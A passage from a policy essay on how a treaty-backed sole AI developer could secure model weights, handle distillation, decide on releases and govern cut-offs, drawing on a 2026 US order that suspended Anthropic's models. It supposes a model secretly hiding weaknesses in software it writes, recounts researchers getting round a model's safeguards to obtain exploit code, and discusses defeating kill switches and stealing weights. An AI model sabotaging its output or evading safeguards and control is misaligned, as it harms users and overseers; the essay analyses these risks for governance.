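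Legal arrangements can add some protection. EnterpriseAM reports that Washington has discussed "data embassies" with Gulf governments, zones where local data laws would not apply. This could stop a local court from ordering the developer to hand over data, but it wouldn't stop a technician from physically probing the hardware. Local hosting also wouldn't make the country independent. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that American officials had to approve chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and were slow to do so.

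A sole developer could post guards from several member countries, including some that distrust the host, at each sealed site. The host's army could still overpower the guards, but it would have to seize the machines openly, and the guards could erase the keys first. Without such guards, the developer should send a sealed model only to a government it would trust with the weights themselves.

### What fifty sites do to the risk

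Every extra site gives thieves another chance, so the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies here too. If each site has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 2% for one site, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. Over ten years, it rises to 18% for one site, 87% for ten and more than 99.9% for fifty. The 2% is an invented figure, as there is little evidence for a better estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a successful thief might have kept quiet.

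The sites would not be fully independent if they used the same chips and software. The third column below is for sites where half of each site's risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose every site at once. This lowers the chance of at least one theft, because the thefts tend to happen together. The last column is for independent sites that are ten times more secure.

| Number of sites | Independent, 2% each | Half the risk shared | Independent, 0.2% each |
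|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 10% |

If the whole risk came from one flaw shared by every site, fifty sites would be more dangerous than one only because somebody would be more likely to find the flaw. Thieves need only one copy, and each of the fifty hosts could take a machine apart in private.

Fifty independent sites would each need a yearly theft risk of about 0.04% to keep the total at 2%, a fiftyfold improvement. The average can also mislead. If 49 sites had a risk of 0.1% each and one careless site had a risk of 20%, the average would be only 0.5%, but the chance of a theft somewhere would be 24%. The developer should judge each proposed site separately and be able to shut down the weakest.

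This is a strong argument for a few well-guarded sites, spread across enough countries that no single government controls them all. Most members would use these sites remotely. They would have less control than they would over a data centre at home, but a theft anywhere would endanger them too.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Even if the weights were perfectly secure, people with access to the model could still distill it by training another model on its answers. The second model would not match the original in everything, but it could acquire some of its abilities.

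American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude and ChatGPT to build Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. The accusation is therefore poor evidence of how much capability distillation can transfer.

Rate limits and account checks help prevent a rival from collecting a model's conversations directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop. A rival could buy them from apps whose users have ordinary accounts. Records of the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how the model reached an answer. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build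 Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such records between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

Know-how can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that training methods are spread over code, documents and people's memories, unlike weights, which can sit in a single file. An employee can reveal some of these methods in a short conversation.

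Withholding the weights is still worthwhile, because an imitator has to pay for the developer's answers and the training, and may end up with a worse model. The treaty could also forbid members and countries in good standing to train on those answers without permission. But the developer shouldn't assume that keeping the weights secret will keep an ability exclusive. If distillation has already spread the ability, withholding the old weights protects less.

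### When could an older or narrow model leave?

A recipient can often do useful work with a model much less capable than the newest one. The health ministry might need only a small model that sorts referrals, which it could run on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national facilities for running open or licensed models in government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that adapting an open model to a national language or specialized field would cost less than $10 million.

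Recipients can also alter such a model to suit their needs. Dennis and colleagues note that open models let local developers build cheaper applications, and that India has made this part of its national AI programme. A country would not need permission to improve the model in a language that the sole developer neglects.

A narrow model can still be dangerous if, for example, it designs toxins, while a general tutor for schoolchildren may be almost harmless. The developer should therefore judge a model by what it can do, not by how many subjects it covers.

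A model's age helps, but it isn't enough either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months. If the ceiling had not changed, outsiders could then lawfully match a model trained with ten times the ceiling, and releasing its weights would add little. If the members kept lowering the ceiling, outsiders might never be able to match the model lawfully.

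Kimi K3 shows how useful open models have become and why they are a concern. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, Kimi never ran code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

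The gap was real, but Kimi could still sometimes break into a weakly defended network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models would have been less likely to help an ordinary customer. Nobody can add such safeguards to copies of Kimi that other people already have.

Tools can make a published model more dangerous long after its release. Later users may give it better software for planning attacks, more time to reason, new training data or help from a second model. A test of its abilities on the day of release would miss all this. A better test would have three parts:

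- Independent testers remove the safeguards, retrain the model on hazardous material and give it the best available tools and plenty of computing time.
- They add an allowance for future tools, based on how much newer tools have improved older models since their release.
- They compare the result with what people could do with models that are already public. The developer may release the weights only if the extra danger is below a limit that members set beforehand.

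Suppose a public model completed 10% of a simulated attack three years ago and completes 30% with today's tools. The developer wants to release a model that completes 25% today, while the best comparable public model completes 20%. If later tools again add 20 points, the two models will complete 45% and 40%, a difference of 5 points. If later tools again triple performance, they will complete 75% and 60%, a difference of 15 points. If the limit on the difference is 10 points, whether the model can be released depends on which assumption is right. The developer should use the larger difference and wait, because it could still release the model next year but could never undo a release.

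If a model passes this test, the developer may as well publish it openly. A recipient could leak it anyway, and open publication spares the developer from having to favour some states or firms over others. Open models are also useful to defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The developer would lose some bargaining power by publishing, since countries that broke the treaty would get the model too.

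If a model's weights are dangerous, giving them only to trusted states doesn't solve the problem, because every recipient would have to keep them secure for as long as they remain dangerous. The developer should keep the model at its own sites and offer the states access through an API.

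## What happens when a state's access is cut off?

A developer that keeps the weights at its own sites can stop serving any country it chooses. A government with power over the developer can make it do the same, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and vetted tiers of one model, on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received an order from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes (2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

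Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. But the administration thought the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence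 of the problem.

The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have published its letters, so the public knows their wording mainly from copies that journalists saw. When members of Congress questioned the order in a letter on 18 June, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts. The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The department now treated API access to a model as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

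On 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in France, several governments asked Lutnick about access for "trusted partners". These could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory and reports that they produced no agreement.

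Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he cleared more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable, the filtered version for the public, remained unavailable, so the first version to return was the one with fewer safeguards, and only for organisations that Anthropic could identify.

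The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

| Users | What they lost on 12 June | When they could get it back |
|---|---|---|
| The public, in every country | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| More than 100 approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
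| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 after the controls ended |
| Mythos partners outside the United States | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |

The last group was the foreign part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had just extended to many power, water and health-care organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the EU negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days.

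### What became of the trusted partners?

By late November the G7 idea had produced no published scheme that an ally could rely on. The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models in August, but kept the text private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

Britain got a separate arrangement. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials judged them secure. It reversed that instruction in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the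 permanence of any outcome".

In November, even close US allies were still asking for access case by case. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, an American congresswoman, was still urging priority access that month for Australia and the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

### What carries over to a monopoly, and what doesn't

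Anthropic could not enforce the distinction the government made because its accounts didn't record nationality. A sole developer would have the same problem if it had to suspend one country but hadn't recorded which country each request came from. National quotas would help, because the developer would already be counting requests by country to ration chip time and could stop one country's requests without stopping everyone's. But a drug firm with laboratories in three countries could still get around a suspension in one by sending its work through the others.

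Spreading the data centres over several countries might not free them from one country's law. On 15 November the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), released a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The rule places duties on whoever holds the chips after export, including foreign data-centre operators (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It had not yet taken effect on 18 November, and it restricts access to computing power, not to models. But a sole developer would probably buy many chips that fall under American export law. If such a rule applied to the developer, the United States could object to a Chinese drug firm using a server in Germany, even if China had joined the treaty.

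Members would therefore need to exempt the developer from their export laws, in both the treaty and their own legislation. A weaker protection would be for the developer to promise to challenge in court any order to cut off service. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would do this if a government ordered it to stop cloud operations in Europe. But a lawsuit might take months, and the hospitals would need the service in the meantime.

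Other features of the case don't apply to a sole international developer. Anthropic was one company under one government, and its customers could switch to its older models or to rivals. But competition protected them less than it might seem, because companies in the same country answer to the same officials. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on the same day that Lutnick eased the order on Mythos.

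Under a monopoly, a cut-off would harm users more, because the next best model might be much weaker. It could also do more for safety, because attackers would lose a dangerous ability if the only model that had it went offline. By contrast, if Anthropic's tests were right, taking Fable away from attackers achieved little, since they could use other models to do what Amazon's researchers had done.

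### Does structured access give one body too much power?

A common objection to structured access is that it centralises power. Whoever runs the servers decides what everyone else may do with the technology, and can change that decision later. Someone who has downloaded an open model doesn't depend on the publisher's goodwill. Shevlane replies that the developer can hand decisions about access to other people, or governments can regulate those decisions.

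The June case weakens this reply. A government took the decision away from the company, but power became no less concentrated, because one cabinet secretary could now approve or remove users at will. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that approving partner lists lets the government control distribution without legislation or a regulatory agency.

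Shevlane is still right that running the servers and deciding who may use them are separate jobs. Separating them spreads power only if the people who decide have to follow rules they can't change alone, give reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, when it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

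### Different rules for a fault, a breach and a quarrel

A sole developer might cut off a user's access because the model has become dangerous, the user has broken the rules, or governments are in a dispute. The treaty should treat these cases separately, because a dangerous fault needs a fast decision by technical experts, a government accused of cheating needs time to answer, and a political dispute is a poor reason to cut off access.

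| Reason | Who decides | Vote | Notice | Appeal | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical danger | Head of safety, then a technical panel | Panel majority within two weeks | None | Retest by the inspection office, at any member's request | An older model, for everyone |
| Breach by a firm or ministry | Vetting office | None | Two weeks, or none if an attack is under way | Independent panel, within 30 days | The public tier, unless the user abused that too |
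| Breach by a state | All members except the accused, after an inspectors' report | Two thirds of members and two thirds of contributions | 30 days | Independent tribunal | Hospitals, water, power and emergency services |
| Political dispute | All members except the state concerned | Four fifths of members and of contributions | One year | Tribunal, which can check the procedure and whether the stated reason is the real one | Full service during the year, then the same essential services |

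These numbers are only a starting point, but the double count in the last two rows, by contributions and by states, matters. It keeps a very large contributor from suspending a small state almost alone, and keeps many small members from suspending the country that pays for most of the machines. The drawback is that a member paying more than a third of contributions can protect an ally from suspension. That is tolerable because the vetting office could still close the accounts that the ally misused.

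Governments will be tempted to describe a quarrel as a technical danger, since that is the fastest way to cut off access. A simple way to check for this is to see whether the order names countries. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a Canadian, so a stop that responds to a jailbreak should apply to both. The US government could answer that it can prosecute Americans who misuse a model but can't easily reach people abroad. That difference is real, but it concerns the users, so the developer should deal with it through vetting and evidence about particular users. An order against all foreigners doesn't distinguish between a hospital in Toronto and a hostile intelligence service.

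The head of safety would also need a standard for deciding how much of a model to stop. After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on added ability. A sole developer could have blocked that one behaviour with a filter, as Anthropic eventually did, and left the rest of the model running. If nobody yet knew how serious the problem was, stopping the whole model for a day or two of testing would be easier to defend than stopping it for 19 days.

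### A member accused of secret training

Suppose one member accuses a rival member of training a model above the ceiling in a hidden data centre. The evidence comes from a spy, and the accuser wants the rival's access cut off immediately.

Under the rules above, the accusation goes to the inspection office first. While inspectors investigate, the accused state keeps its ordinary service, but the developer suspends uses that could help a secret project, such as fine-tuning and running large numbers of automated researchers. It also lowers the cap on how many copies of the model the state can run at once and watches for bulk collection of the model's answers. These limits require some evidence and should end after 30 days unless the inspectors ask for more time. Otherwise a rival could slow a country's laboratories just by repeating the accusation.

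If the state refuses to let inspectors in, the refusal is itself a breach, and the members can vote on it. If the inspectors find nothing, the developer restores full service and gives back the lost chip time over the following months. If they find a forbidden model, two thirds of the other members can suspend everything except the minimum service.

A state caught cheating would lose its frontier access, its profits and its right to buy chips, which is a heavy penalty for most governments, but the developer would keep serving its hospitals. A total cut-off would punish patients for a decision their government made in secret. It would also leave the government with less to lose by finishing its own model, which by then might be the only good one it could get. The health ministry could let the secret project use the hospital allowance, but the developer could reduce that risk by giving the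 ministry a narrow model that only sorts referrals, through the systems it has already registered.

### A fault that stops the model everywhere

Suppose testers discover that the newest model has been hiding weaknesses in some of the software it writes, and nobody knows which programs are affected. The head of safety stops the model in every country within the hour, without notice or a vote.

If access to the model is stopped because of a fault, the stop has to include the developer's own staff and the governments that host the servers. If they could keep using the model, everyone else would suspect that the fault was an excuse. Inspectors would still need isolated copies to study the fault, and a team from several members could supervise their work.

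The health ministry then moves to an older model. Stopping the new model frees the machines it was running on, which reduces the need for extra chips. The developer still has to keep the older model ready, and the ministry has to test its referral software on it regularly. But if both models learned from the same faulty training data, the older one might have the same flaw, so at least one fallback should be a separately trained model. Hospitals should also keep a way of sorting referrals by hand.

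A two-week limit suits restrictions on one function or group of users, but a stop this serious shouldn't lapse because the panel failed to meet. The model should stay off until a majority of the panel votes to restart it. The panel would have to publish its reasons every two weeks while the stop lasted. Complaints from hospitals in every country would put plenty of pressure on the panel to restart the model, and probably too much.

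### How many founders should it take to press the switch?

If the host government had taken over the building, the head of safety might be unable to act, but the kill switches that Forethought would give the nine founders could still shut the site down.

If one switch stops the whole service, any one of nine governments can halt hospitals in every member state. It can also threaten to do so during a trade dispute, and the threat may be more useful to it than pressing the switch. A thief or a faulty device could also stop the service.

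Requiring two or three founders to act together makes a wrongful stop much less likely. To use invented figures, suppose each of the nine switches has an independent 2% chance of wrongful use in a year, and that in a real takeover by one founder, each of the other eight has an even chance of acting in time.

| Founders who must act | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real takeover |
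|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 85.5% |

Requiring two founders to stop access instead of one would remove over 90% of wrongful stops and lose little protection if the founders decided independently. In practice, allies tend to act together. Two close allies might both press their switches in a quarrel, or both hesitate to act against a third.

The developer could also limit what each switch does. One founder might be able to stop a single country's sites for 24 hours. Extending the stop would require a second founder's agreement, and stopping every site would require the agreement of a much larger group. If half the machines were in the United States, stopping them would halve the developer's capacity, so it would have to drop its less urgent work. But a ministry in Canada could keep its hospitals running by using servers in Japan.

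The switch also has to work against soldiers who control the building. If it works by sending a stop signal, they can block the signal by cutting the cable. Machines that need a permission signal every few minutes would stop when the cable was cut, but an ordinary network failure would stop them too. Allowing several hours between signals and sending them over several separate connections would prevent most accidental stops, but the longer interval would also give the soldiers several hours with a running model. The switch also can't recover weights that the soldiers have already copied.

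### A fuel bank, and why computing is harder to store

A shutdown switch protects members from a captured developer, but it doesn't give a state that has been cut off access to the models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar supply problem for nuclear fuel. Countries with power reactors may fear that a supplier will refuse to sell them enriched uranium for political reasons, and some might respond by building their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

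The IAEA's board approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium in 2010. The reserve is in Kazakhstan and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for one full core of a large reactor. Donors, including the United States, the EU and a private foundation, gave about $150 million. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also made transit agreements with Russia and China.

A country can buy from the bank if

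- politics or some other exceptional event, not a technical or commercial problem, has interrupted its supply;
- it can't get fuel on the market or from another state;
- it has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA in force;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its nuclear material, and its board is not considering any inspection problem there.

The country pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to restock. The Director General applies the criteria, so the country doesn't have to win a political vote during a crisis. It doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium either.

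No country is known to have drawn on the bank. It may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the ordinary market may have worked well enough. The bank's record therefore gives little evidence of how it would perform under pressure. Members of a sole AI developer would have no other supplier to turn to and would have given up the right to build their own models, so they would need a reserve much sooner.

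Stored fuel also has advantages over a running service. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, so an operator whose supply is cut off has months to find another supplier, whereas a ministry's software stops getting answers within seconds. Stored uranium needs little besides guards, while a model needs working chips, electricity, network connections and staff every day. A developer can also withdraw access to a model by changing an account setting, but a supplier can't take back fuel remotely once it has reached a reactor.

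The nearest equivalent to the fuel bank would be a bank of running servers in several countries that don't usually take the same side. The servers would normally do work that can wait, and switch to serving hospitals and emergency services when a member lost its access. An older model would be enough for most of this and would put less at risk if someone stole it. A few members might also want a sealed copy at home as insurance. As with the fuel bank, an official would apply criteria the members had agreed on beforehand. A state that had lost access through its own breach would get only the minimum service.

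Like the fuel bank, such a reserve could help only a few users at a time. Members would also need to know that it worked, so each could run its essential services from the reserve for one day a year, preferably without telling hospitals the date in advance.
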